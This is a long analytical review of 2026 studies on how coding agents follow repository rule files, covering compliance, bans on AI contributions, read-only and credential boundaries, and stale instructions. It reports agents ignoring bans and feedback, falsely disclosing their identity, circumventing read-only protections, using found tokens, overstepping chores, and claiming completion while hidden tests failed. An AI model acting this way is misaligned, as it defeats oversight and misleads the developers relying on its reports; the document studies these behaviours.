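These experiments measured how often agents followed a rule, but not why they missed it. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes that beyond some point, each new rule competes with the others for the model's attention. Eliav's essays fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that it is hard to write a short text containing dozens of required words.

An agent may also be more likely to skip a rule when the task is demanding and the rule doesn't help with it. While working out how several parts of a dashboard fit together, an agent can easily leave out a comment that does nothing for the dashboard. The high compliance rates on McMillan's two smallest tasks are consistent with this. However, once McMillan accounted for differences between tasks, sessions with more markers passed about as many tests as sessions with fewer, so following the rule did not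 visibly harm the work.

Distance in the context window may also matter, because the rule file falls further behind the text the agent is producing as it reads and writes code. But distance doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since compliance fell in component files without a matching fall in page and layout files. Many of the first omissions also came within the first few functions, which doesn't fit well with this explanation.

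*ContextEcho* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that rule-following declines steadily with distance. It examines recorded Claude Code and Codex sessions for changes in how the model presents itself, such as its tone. These changes could appear by the earliest point measured and then persist, rather than grow as the session went on. However, a change in tone is not the same as a failure to follow a project's rules.

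McMillan suggests that early and late omissions may have different causes. An agent that misses the marker in its second function may never have adopted the rule, while one that misses it in the fifteenth may have drifted from it. The remedy would depend on which cause is more common. Reminders during a session might help with drift. McMillan recommends hooks that repeat the rule but did not test them. Dhuri planned to compare agents that saw the rules once with agents that saw them again at every step, but never ran the second group.

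Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that conditional phrasing gives the agent an extra chance to overlook the rule, because it first has to judge whether its own action meets the condition. This is plausible, but compliance rates alone can't confirm it.

### Would harder rules behave the same way?

Both experiments used a marker because it is easy to count, but McMillan warns that the results may not carry over to more demanding rules. "Always run the test suite before reporting completion" requires the agent to choose a command, wait for it and deal with any failures. A rule that database changes need a matching migration requires the agent to recognise such a change and then edit a second file. A long or badly organised rule file could make these rules harder to follow even if it has no effect on a one-line comment. Voria and colleagues found that compliance in real projects differed between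 categories of instruction, which is another reason not to treat a code comment as typical.

In some ways the marker is harder to follow than an ordinary rule. It is unrelated to the task, no test fails without it, and models don't write it by habit. The agent also has to remember it for every function, perhaps 15 times in a session. A rule such as "use pnpm" may come up only once, when the agent installs a package, so a team can infer little about that rule from a decline in marker use from one function to the next.

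These experiments also don't test the most common advice, which is to be specific. Anthropic prefers "Use 2-space indentation" to "Format code properly", and GitHub's *How to write a great agents.md* attributes most failures among the more than 2,500 files it covers to vagueness, though it doesn't explain how it identified a failure. The advice is sensible, because an agent can't reliably follow a rule without knowing what it requires. But it's hard to score whether an agent followed a vague rule, so a fair comparison would need people to judge whether the agent did what the team wanted.

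## Does a rule file hold when the rule says stop?

Two rules in the sample file, running the tests and disclosing the agent's help in the pull request, each add a step to the work, but the agent can still deliver the fix the developer wanted. A restraint rule such as "Never touch the production database" can require the agent to leave the task undone. If a developer asks it to correct a customer's address in that database, the agent has to leave the address alone and say why.

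Some restraint rules still let the agent finish its task. An agent that may not push to main can open a pull request, and one that may not edit files under generated/ can change the source they come from. Other rules forbid the whole task. The llama.cpp project, which makes software for running language models on ordinary computers, doesn't accept pull requests written mostly by AI. In the copy of its AGENTS.md that Debian distributes, an agent must "STOP IMMEDIATELY" when a user asks it to fix an issue, and send the user to the contributor guide. If the user insists, the agent should warn them that reviewers are less likely to accept the work.

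Handover rules reserve part of the work for a person. Under one of Scientific Python's sample policies for projects, AI-assisted pull requests are accepted only if a human directed the tool, reviewed every line and can explain the change. The contributor also has to answer the reviewers personally. To meet those conditions, an agent has to stop at some point and bring in the developer.

### A test built from real policies

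In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou tested four agents on policies like these. They collected 455 rules about AI contributions from 102 open-source communities. From these they built a benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, with 106 issues (mostly small, self-contained bugs) in 49 repositories. Each issue tests one of four kinds of rule:

- Refuse: the project bans AI contributions, so the agent has to decline and give the ban as its reason.
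- Hand over: the agent has to leave a certain step, such as opening the pull request, to a person.
- Disclose: the agent has to state truthfully which company's AI it is.
- Verify: the agent has to run at least one of the checks that the project requires. A failed check still counts.

The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Codex with either GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.5. Each received the issue and a copy of the repository as it was before the real fix, and had to produce commits and a pull request description. None of this work was submitted to the actual projects. A script checked facts such as which commands had run, and a language model judged the rest from the record, citing evidence for each answer.

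Yang, He and Zhou did not credit an agent with refusing if it had only failed at the task. In projects with a ban, GPT-5.3-Codex ended 19 runs without producing a contribution. They read the records of those runs and found that it had given up on the bug or not solved it, and had never mentioned the policy.

They compared four conditions. In the first, they left the repository untouched. In the second, they added a sentence to AGENTS.md saying that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the repository's policy. In the third, they quoted the exact rule in AGENTS.md. They had confirmed beforehand that every harness loads the file, so the quoted rule was in the context from the start. In the fourth, an agent that had broken the rule in the untouched repository received one message that named the clause and asked the agent to fix its submission.

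### Agents rarely look up the policy

In the untouched repositories, agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs, or 3.5%. This count leaves out cases where the harness had already loaded the rule. In 242 of the 248 violations in these runs, the agent never opened the policy file.

The agents mostly read the issue and the code and then started work, whereas a person contributing to a project for the first time would usually look at the contributor guide. Even in SWE-CC, where the prompt told agents to consult the guide, in most runs they didn't try to fetch it. A project that keeps its ban in a separate policy file should therefore assume that most agents won't see the ban.

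This also makes the untouched condition a limited test of restraint, because an agent that breaks a ban it never read hasn't chosen to ignore it. The quoted-rule and feedback conditions are better tests because the agent had the text in both.

### What quoting and feedback changed

The table shows compliance per run. The feedback rows also count runs that had already complied without feedback.

| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
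|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Untouched | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| | Reminder | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| | Quoted | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| | Feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Verify | Untouched | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| | Reminder | 48% | 8% | 84% | 46% |
| | Quoted | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| | Feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Refuse | Untouched | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Reminder | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
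| | Quoted | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| | Feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Hand over | Untouched | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Feedback | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Quoting the disclosure rule helped three of the four agents a good deal. Quoting had almost no effect on verification, where the agents seem to have followed their own habits whatever AGENTS.md contained. Feedback fixed the verification problem. GPT-5.3-Codex had run a required check in 1 of 25 runs, but it ran the check in all 27 runs that received a single feedback message.

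Some agents also gave false disclosures. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude. In other runs, agents ticked a box in the project's template declaring that no AI had been involved. GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55% after feedback, largely because it so often named the wrong company. The harness usually has the model's name, so it could fill it in automatically.

Refusal rates hardly improved. GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 runs when AGENTS.md quoted the ban, and the other three agents never did. After feedback that named the ban and asked the agent to withdraw its contribution, Sonnet did so in 7 of 30 runs, DeepSeek in 4 of 27, GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30 and GPT-5.5 in none. According to the paper's abstract, agents never refuse under any condition, which is slightly stronger than these figures support. DeepSeek asked a person to take over in 3 of 9 runs after feedback,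 and the others never did. The paper's table marks handover as "not estimable" for runs with a reminder or a quoted rule.

Yang, He and Zhou conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work but not instructions that undo it. This fits the feedback results, where the agent had already finished a fix and had to give it up. It fits the quoted rule less well, because that ban was in the context before the agent had written any code. There was nothing to undo, yet refusals were even rarer. A simpler description is that the agents accepted almost any instruction about the task except to leave it undone.

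The paper suggests this happens because training rewards agents for finishing tasks and never for declining one. That is plausible, but the experiment can't test it. The paper also argues that more capable models are more stubborn, since GPT-5.5 withdrew no contributions and GPT-5.3-Codex withdrew two. A difference of two runs in 30 is far too small to support this, and GPT-5.5 was also the only agent that refused when the rule was quoted.

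### What zero out of 30 means

A result of 0% from 30 runs doesn't mean that the agent would never refuse. If its true refusal rate is p, the chance of seeing no refusals in n independent runs is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The usual 95% interval extends up to the value of p at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

```
(1 - p)^30 = 0.025   gives   p = 0.116
(1 - p)^9  = 0.025   gives   p = 0.336
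```

An agent that refused in none of 30 runs could have a true refusal rate as high as 11.6%. Most of the handover results come from only nine runs per agent, where a count of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 33.6%. By the same method, Sonnet's 7 withdrawals in 30 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 42%.

Each of these intervals is for a single agent. With untouched repositories, all four agents scored zero on both kinds of restraint rule, and it is unlikely that all of their true rates are near the top of the range. There is still too little handover data to conclude much more than that handing over was uncommon.

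Even the highest refusal rate in the range would be little help to a project with a ban. If agents with the rule in their context refused one time in nine, maintainers would still have to deal with the other eight contributions.

### The user had asked for the contribution

In every run, the agent had a direct request to fix the issue. The FAQ for AGENTS.md, as Augment Code quoted it in September 2026, says that "explicit user chat prompts override everything". An agent that fixes the issue despite a ban in AGENTS.md is therefore following the format's convention.

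But the request was to fix a bug, and most users probably wouldn't want to submit a fix that the project's maintainers have said they will reject. A helpful agent might write the fix for the user's own copy and warn them not to submit it. RepoComplianceBench would count that as a violation, because it treats the finished commits and description as a submission. The refusal rate therefore doesn't show how often agents didn't tell the user about the ban, which is arguably the worse failure.

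The user's request can't be the whole explanation either. In the feedback condition, the latest message in the session told the agent to withdraw, and most agents still kept the contribution. Some evidence also suggests that models don't always rank the user above the project. In a pilot, *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) gave nine older models pairs of conflicting instructions in different places. On average, the models followed project files as often as user requests. But the pilot used only four invented conflicts, and possibly none of them involved giving up a task.

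Agents treat bans outside software projects similarly. In *ScrapeBench*, a benchmark on collecting data from websites, users told agents to scrape 1,626 popular sites that prohibit it. Most agents complied with the prohibition less than 5% of the time, and compliance stayed low even when they had checked the site's terms. Yet on 269 sites that allow scraping, agents regularly refused. The agents could decline a request, but whether they did had little to do with the site's rules.

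### Prohibitions that did hold

Prohibitions were evidently no harder for agents to follow than other rules. In the main part of their study, Huang and colleagues scored 12 models on 256 rules across 60 coding tasks. The models broke 20.8% of the rules that forbade something or set an upper limit, and 23.8% of the rules that demanded an action or set a minimum. The exact rates are uncertain because a language model made most of these judgements, and it agreed with human reviewers only 69% of the time in an earlier check. One of the study's examples is a rule against creating cache files, which an agent can obey while still doing everything it was asked to do.

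*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) provides the best evidence that a restraint rule can work. Lim and Neo cut off 100 real Claude Code sessions partway and had a language model continue each one, playing both the user and the computer. The agent needed to change a file that turned out to be read-only. With no rule about read-only files, the three models tested got around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. An agent could reasonably take a read-only file for a setup mistake, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a project instruction, presented like a CLAUDE.md file, that prohibited editing such files or changing their permissions.

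GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped breaking the rule, with no violations in 100 sessions each. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still broke it in 13. In one of those sessions, it acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint and then looked for ways around it. In another, it broke the rule, reread it, and after that left the file alone and made the change elsewhere.

A drop from around 90 violations to none is a far bigger effect than RepoComplianceBench found for bans or handover rules. A language model scored the sessions. A person reviewed ten of its verdicts on read-only files, could decide eight, and agreed with the model on all eight, so the scoring was probably sound. However, the sessions were simulated and ended after at most three exchanges with the user, and longer ones might have given the agents more reason to try again.

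The rule about read-only files may have worked much better than the ban on AI contributions because it forbids a specific action, so the agent can still report the obstacle or do the rest of the task. Under the ban, the agent has nothing to deliver. The difference could also come from the models, which varied between the studies, and no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of rule with everything else held constant.

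It may also help to put the limit in the request. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless chores, such as tidying a folder where one of the old files was the only copy of a set of production passwords. When the prompt included a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do, Claude Code never overstepped. When the researchers removed only that paragraph, it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios. The user set these limits for the job at hand, so agents might be less likely to follow a line written in a rule file six months ago.

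The harness made an even larger difference. OpenHands, which tends to ask before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on the harness. Overstepping can do serious damage. In one incident that Qu and colleagues cite, the company PocketOS lost its production database to an agent in Cursor.

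A rule that said when to stop worked poorly in a small comparison. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) describes three runs in which Claude Code was told to finish each phase within 30 iterations of its loop. Phases frequently ran over, and one reached 67. Another system, whose program counted the iterations and cut the agent off, stayed within its limits. The agent in the first system may have lost count.

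### A rule file beside a filter

Dhuri set out to compare a rule file with a control that doesn't depend on the model. Three agents took part: Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Each worked on small projects that tempted it to cross one of four boundaries:

- A service refuses the agent's request, and the documentation mentions an older route, marked "do not use", that would get the job done.
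- The agent's access token has expired, but a more powerful one is lying in a file, and the documentation describes an administrator's command that deletes data.
- A document or other material that the agent reads tells it to send its token to a certain address.
- A file in the project recommends an invented software package for something that Python can already do.

Each boundary had five projects. For these projects, Dhuri added one sentence about the boundary being tested to the 278-word rule file. Every agent did each project once with no rule file, once with the rules and once with a neutral file of about the same length that had no rules to check. Agents normally ask the user before a risky action, but these permission prompts were off throughout, so the results don't show what the prompts would have prevented.

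At the first three boundaries, a filter between the agent and the service blocked and recorded any request on the project's list of forbidden requests. The filter contained no language model.

Agents made forbidden requests in 3 of 45 runs without the rule file and in 2 of 45 with it. All five of those runs used OpenCode with DeepSeek, and the filter blocked every forbidden request. In one run with the rule file, the agent made seven such requests and mentioned only at the end that the rule file also required a second person's approval.

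Dhuri planned to run these projects both with and without the filter. Because of an error in the run script, the runs with no file and the runs with the rules all used the filter, and only the neutral file was tested without it. The study therefore can't show how often agents would have crossed these three boundaries with only the rule file to stop them. Dhuri found the error more than two weeks later and reported it in the paper.

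The attempts are still informative, because an agent's first forbidden request came before the filter had blocked anything. But 3 out of 45 without the file and 2 out of 45 with it are too few to compare. The true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 18% without the file and about 1% to 15% with it. If the file halved the rate from 6.7% to 3.3%, a study would need roughly 670 runs in each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

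The agents also behaved well without any rules, so there was little for the file to improve. When the service refused their request, they stopped and reported it in all 30 runs, 15 with the file and 15 without. No agent installed the invented package, with or without the file, although that boundary had no filter. With the neutral file and no filter at all, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs.

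One result does suggest the rules had an effect. Without them, OpenCode used the token it had found in all five runs at the second boundary. With the neutral file, it did so in four of five. The rule file prohibited agents from using any credential they hadn't been given for the task. With that rule in place, no found token reached the service, though OpenCode tried once and the filter stopped it. This is a large change, and the neutral file didn't produce it. But there were only five runs per condition, and this is one of many things Dhuri measured, so it could be a fluke.

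The study doesn't show whether rule files stop agents from crossing a boundary, because the agents seldom tried to cross one. Each time an agent did try, the filter blocked it, and the filter would have done the same in an empty repository.

But a filter can only block what someone has listed. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files and found a matching built-in control for only about 4% to 16% of them.

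### One line, two readings

The same study shows how differently agents can read one sentence. In its main part, Gemini CLI joined the other three agents in building features for small business programs. Dhuri scored the results with tests the agents couldn't see. With the rule file, three agents scored within 2.5 points of their results without it, but Codex CLI fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

The cause was a rule about repeated requests. If a shop's website sends the same payment request twice because the connection dropped, the customer should pay only once. Programs often prevent a second charge with an idempotency key, a label the sender attaches to a request so the receiver can recognise a repeat. The rule file required such a key for any operation "that can be retried", with webhooks (automatic messages between programs) and payment calls as examples.

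Codex CLI applied this to operations for which the tasks hadn't mentioned keys, such as issuing a new access key to a user. Its programs then rejected any request without an idempotency key. The hidden tests never sent one, so many failed. Codex CLI wrote its own tests to match its interpretation, and those passed. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported the task complete when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed.

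The strict reading has good support. Almost any request can be retried, the payment calls were only examples, and another line in the file required the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. But that line also included the qualifier "consistent with the task" and a warning against inventing scope, and the file required agents to implement exactly what each task asked. The other three agents gave more weight to those limits. Dhuri hadn't noticed the clash beforehand and wrote the hidden tests to match the looser reading. With different tests, Codex CLI might have been the only agent to pass.

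In this case Codex CLI followed a rule that added work and overrode one that told it to do no more than the task required. That resembles the pattern in RepoComplianceBench, but the other three agents did the opposite, so it's weak evidence for a general tendency. The size of the loss is also uncertain because it came from 6 of 12 projects, Codex CLI attempted each project only once with the file, and a mistake in a project's first step carried over to the next two. Codex CLI passed every hidden test with the neutral file. Naming the operations that needed a key would probably have prevented the loss, but Dhuri didn't test a reworded rule.

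## Does the file improve the work, and when does following it do harm?

Developers keep rule files because they expect better work from their agents, but compliance rates don't measure whether the work improves. An agent could follow every rule and fix no more bugs than before. Following a rule could also make its work worse, as when Codex CLI lost almost a third of its test score because it interpreted one sentence strictly.

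### Tasks solved with and without a file

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four agents the same programming tasks with and without a rule file. The figures below come from the June revision of the paper, first posted in February.

The first set of tasks was SWE-bench Lite, 300 real issues from 11 popular Python projects that had no rule files. The researchers built the second set, CtxBench, with 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had committed a rule file. An agent solved a task if its code passed the tests. Agents attempted the tasks in both sets without a rule file and with one that an agent had generated using its tool's recommended setup command. On CtxBench, they also attempted the tasks with the developers' own file.

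| Agent | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, generated | CtxBench, no file | CtxBench, generated | CtxBench, developers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
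| Average | 48.8% | 48.3% | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither kind of file made a detectable difference compared with no file. Generated files lowered the average by about half a point on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and 2 points on CtxBench (p = 0.37), and developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). All three changes are small enough to be chance. Developers' files may still have an effect that matters to many teams. Their p-value is consistent with a true effect anywhere from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6.

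The only significant result was that developers' files beat generated ones by about 4 points. The paper gives this as 7%, which is the relative difference.

Some summaries made the result sound worse for rule files than it is. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) says that generated files reduce success rates by about 3%, but it may be relying on the earlier version of the paper it summarizes. The revised figures show that generated files add cost for no visible gain, but not that they make agents less capable.

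### Where the extra cost comes from

Generated files raised the cost of running the model by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CtxBench. Developers' files raised it by about 19%, averaged over the four agents. The increase is small in dollars. For example, Claude Code's average cost per CtxBench task rose from $1.15 to $1.30 with the developers' file.

Tasks cost more with a file in the context because the agents did more work. They ran more tests, searched more and read more files. The length of the file doesn't seem to be the reason, since tasks with longer files didn't cost noticeably more. The agents also used the tools the file named. They ran uv, a program that installs Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They used repository-specific tools 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times when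 it didn't. Part of the gap for uv may only reflect which projects already use it, but the agents don't appear to have ignored the file in these records.

Instructions on testing account for much of the cost. When the researchers removed them from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost on CtxBench fell from $0.47 to $0.37 per task, and its success rate barely changed. A team might still want to pay for those tests.

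Including a repository overview in the rule file, as many guides recommend, didn't noticeably reduce the number of steps agents took to reach the first relevant file. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps with an overview, partly because it searched for the rule file and reread it, sometimes repeatedly, even though the text was already in its context.

Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that generated files mostly repeat the project's other documentation. To check, they deleted that documentation and ran three of the agents again. Generated files then improved success by 2.7% on average. The researchers advise developers to leave generated files out for now, and to write down only what an agent needs and can't find in the README.

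### A study that found savings

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about cost in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They took 124 merged pull requests from ten repositories, reset each project to its state just before the merge, and had Codex make the change with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, median running time fell 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and median output tokens fell 16.6%.

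The second figure, a 16.6% cut, covers only the text the model writes, which was about 2,900 tokens in the median run without a file. Later papers often call it a cut in "token consumption", as Voria and colleagues do, but median input was more than 100,000 tokens without the file and rose by 3.4% with it. Mean input fell by almost 10%, which suggests that the file shortened a few very long runs, but that change wasn't statistically significant.

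Much of the disagreement comes from the studies measuring different things. Gloaguen and colleagues measured cost, which includes the charge for everything the model reads at every step. Lulla and colleagues measured running time, which depends heavily on how much the model writes, so the same session could finish sooner without costing less.

The tasks and files also differed. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of at most 100 lines in at most five files, while the CtxBench changes averaged 119 lines and reached 1,973. They also kept only repositories whose AGENTS.md covered conventions, architecture and a project description, so the files in Lulla and colleagues' study were probably more informative than most.

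The larger weakness is that Lulla and colleagues didn't test whether the code worked. They checked 50 of the results to confirm the agent had made a real attempt, which rules out empty answers but not wrong ones. An agent could finish 28 seconds sooner by skipping a test, which wouldn't help the developer.

### Later evaluations

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex with and without the file on 17 tasks from three Python repositories. With the file, Claude Code's pass rate rose from 53.3% to 55.6%, while Codex's fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. The experiment was too small to show much about success rates, because by Khatri's estimate it would have missed even a 30-point effect more than four times in ten.

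Khatri's account of the failures is more useful. In one task, the agent had to keep a program's login token valid. It retried the request after the token had failed, but the correct solution refreshed the token before that happened. The agent had picked the wrong design and wasn't missing a fact about the project that an AGENTS.md could have supplied. The other near misses Khatri examined were similar.

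Claude Code worked differently with one of the three files, which included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. It ran the whole suite an average of 2.4 times per run with the file and 3.7 times without it, and the runs with the file were about ten minutes shorter. This rests on five tasks at most, and Codex showed no such change, so the difference could be chance. But it shows how both findings on cost could be right, since a warning against a slow command saves time and instructions to test more add to it.

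A weaker agent showed the clearest gain in task success. Shepard and Albrecht had a small open-weight model invent bugs in a repository, try to fix them, and revise its guidance file when its attempts went wrong. With the refined file, the same model solved 33.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 28.3% with a more generic file and 25.5% with none. The model improved by producing usable patches more often; about 59% of those patches were correct in every condition. The researchers limited the model to 16,000 tokens of context, so it couldn't read much of the repository. An agent that can read more of it presumably gains less from the file.

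It is also unclear how much the particular rules matter. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites an experiment in which randomly chosen rules worked about as well as rules people had selected, and only prohibitions helped on their own.

All of these success rates come from tests, which don't measure many of the things people write rule files for. For example, following "Use logging, not print" has no effect on whether a bug fix works. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked at code quality in open-source projects before and after they adopted coding agents. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, a standard measure of how hard code is to follow rose by 53% in those that had committed no AI configuration and by 27% in those that had. Teams that write such files may also review code more carefully, and the researchers present the result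 only as a hypothesis.

### How much of the text is out of date

A stale rule no longer matches the code or the way the project works. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports outdated references to code in the rule files of 23.0% of 356 repositories. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* counts individual mentions of files and folders instead, and reports that only about 2.2% of 41,090 mentions in 3,346 projects were really wrong, a smaller share than in the same projects' READMEs.

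The two figures are closer than they look, because one counts repositories and the other counts single mentions:

```
mentions per project:                   41,090 / 3,346 = 12.3
chance of at least one wrong mention:   1 - 0.978^12.3 = 0.24
```

If the errors were spread evenly, about 24% of projects would have at least one. The studies checked different things, so the close match is partly luck, but a small error rate per line is enough to affect many projects.

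Well-run projects have stale rules too. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, found that an instruction file still listed version 18 of the web library React for 13 days after Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19. In OpenAI's Codex repository, an AGENTS.md file included an instruction for 24 days to update a document that no longer existed.

### When the file contradicts the code

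Xu and Wu tested what agents do with a stale convention. They built 40 small Python projects in which the rule file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. In one project, the file required print while every module used logging. The agent had to add a feature that involved four or five such choices. They tested 16 pairs of conventions in both directions, so a model's bias toward one convention couldn't explain the results. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each did every project twice with a corrective sentence and twice without it, for 320 runs.

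Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices matched the file and 4.2% matched the code. The agents had usually noticed the contradiction. Claude Code mentioned it in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, yet still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices in those runs. In one reply, it described the existing modules as violating CLAUDE.md.

Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the original tests failed after 17 of those rewrites. In one project it replaced a named list of columns with plain text values, as AGENTS.md required, and the project's tests could no longer find the list.

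Xu and Wu attribute this to the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the rule file above the code. The results fit that explanation, though the experiment didn't vary how the file was delivered. The ranking protects agents from instructions planted in web pages, as Xu and Wu explain, but it also lets anyone who can edit the rule file instruct the agent.

The corrective sentence in the user's personal rule file told the agent to follow the existing code whenever documentation and code disagree, and to list every inconsistency in its final reply. With this instruction, 91.4% of choices matched the code, no agent rewrote existing modules, and all 160 runs passed their tests. Both agents also reported the conflicts in every run, so the team would have learned which lines to correct.

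### When the code is the wrong guide

The agents in that experiment couldn't tell that the file, rather than the code, was outdated. Suppose a team decides to replace print with logging and writes the new rule in the file before changing the old modules. The file is now right, but an agent sees the same kind of conflict between file and code as in Xu and Wu's projects. With the corrective sentence in place, it would keep writing print.

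*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Many such rules describe the architecture a team wants but hasn't built yet.

In those cases a project needs a written rule, because agents otherwise copy the code they see. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, had four models add a function to a small web application whose existing functions all went against the models' usual habits. The models followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials. In four open-source projects, agents on their own produced working code in the desired new style in 0 of 120 trials. With a rule in the file that the harness loads, they did so in 117 of 120.

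"Follow the existing code" can also be ambiguous. Zhu and colleagues found that agents adopted a pattern 96% of the time when three files for the same part of the application used it, but only 4% of the time when the three files belonged to a neighbouring part. In a half-converted project, the result of Xu and Wu's sentence would therefore depend on which files the agent was working beside.

A team can avoid the problem by writing down which source takes precedence, for example "new code uses logging, even though older modules still use print". Xu and Wu's sentence is better suited to a project where nobody has maintained the file.

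If nobody will correct a stale convention, deleting it may be the next best thing. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents code that demonstrated good practice, such as storing money as whole cents. When a written standard agreed with the code, agents chose the better practice every time. With only the code to go on, they chose it in 33% of decisions, and with a standard that required the worse practice, they never did.

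### Commands and paths that no longer work

A wrong convention goes into the finished code, where a reviewer can see it. A wrong path usually doesn't end up in the code, because the agent tries it, finds nothing there and looks elsewhere. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, using three stale lines from real repositories. In 732 runs in Claude Code, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 small bugs with the line left stale, corrected or removed.

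The table shows how many runs used the old path.

| Stale line | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of some code (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whatever the file contained, but an outdated command in the file interfered with how they checked the fix. The pyflow file gave the command `pytest tests/ifds`, but the tests had moved to another folder in July 2026, so the command ran no tests. The agents had piped the output through another program to shorten it. That program finished normally, so the harness recorded a success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the fix ran no tests.

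Sonnet usually noticed the problem and tried again. It needed 7.8 tool calls per run with the stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. Haiku's runs varied too much to show a difference. Two extra calls are few, but they recur in every later session that runs the stale command, and a one-line edit would fix it.

No agent made that edit. In the 133 runs that used an old path, agents found the right place 130 times but mentioned the problem in their final report only 21 times, and they never suggested correcting the file. Leaving the documentation alone was reasonable because the task was to fix a bug, and an agent asked to maintain the file might well have corrected it. But a developer who read only the finished code had no reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

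Correcting the line was the only repair that always worked. Deleting it worked less well here than it did for a bad convention. With the test command deleted, Sonnet still needed 7.8 calls because it had to find out how pyflow runs its tests. In aghub, agents guessed the old folder from the code's layout in a quarter of the runs.

Stale text can also cause bugs that are easy to miss. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a game project in which an old specification led an agent to write code that calculated combat damage from fields the developers had since replaced. The code looked fine, and the bug appeared only in testing.

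### Why agents ignore some rules and obey wrong ones

Agents overlook many rules but still follow some stale ones, and the study of stale paths offers the best clue as to why. All three lines were in the context from the start, but agents used one of them almost always and another never. They used a line when they needed its information for the task. Every fix in pyflow ends with running the tests, so the agent needs a test command, and the file has one. No task in cog required the file whose location was out of date.

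Xu and Wu's conventions work in the same way. An agent that adds a feature has to report messages somehow, and using print takes no more effort than using logging, so the rule settles a choice the agent has to make anyway. Lim and Neo's rule about read-only files is similar, because the agent ran into such a file and had to decide what to do. But an agent can finish the job without ever considering whether to disclose AI help or add an audit comment to each function.

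This can't be the whole explanation, because most agents that received direct feedback about a ban on AI contributions still kept their work. Something else seems to explain why agents break rules that require them to give up the task.

If the pattern holds, though, a project can't rely on its agents to ignore a stale rule. Test commands and coding conventions apply to almost every task, so agents are likely to follow them. These rules also describe the code, so they go out of date when it changes.

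## Why do people take a committed rule file for enforced policy?

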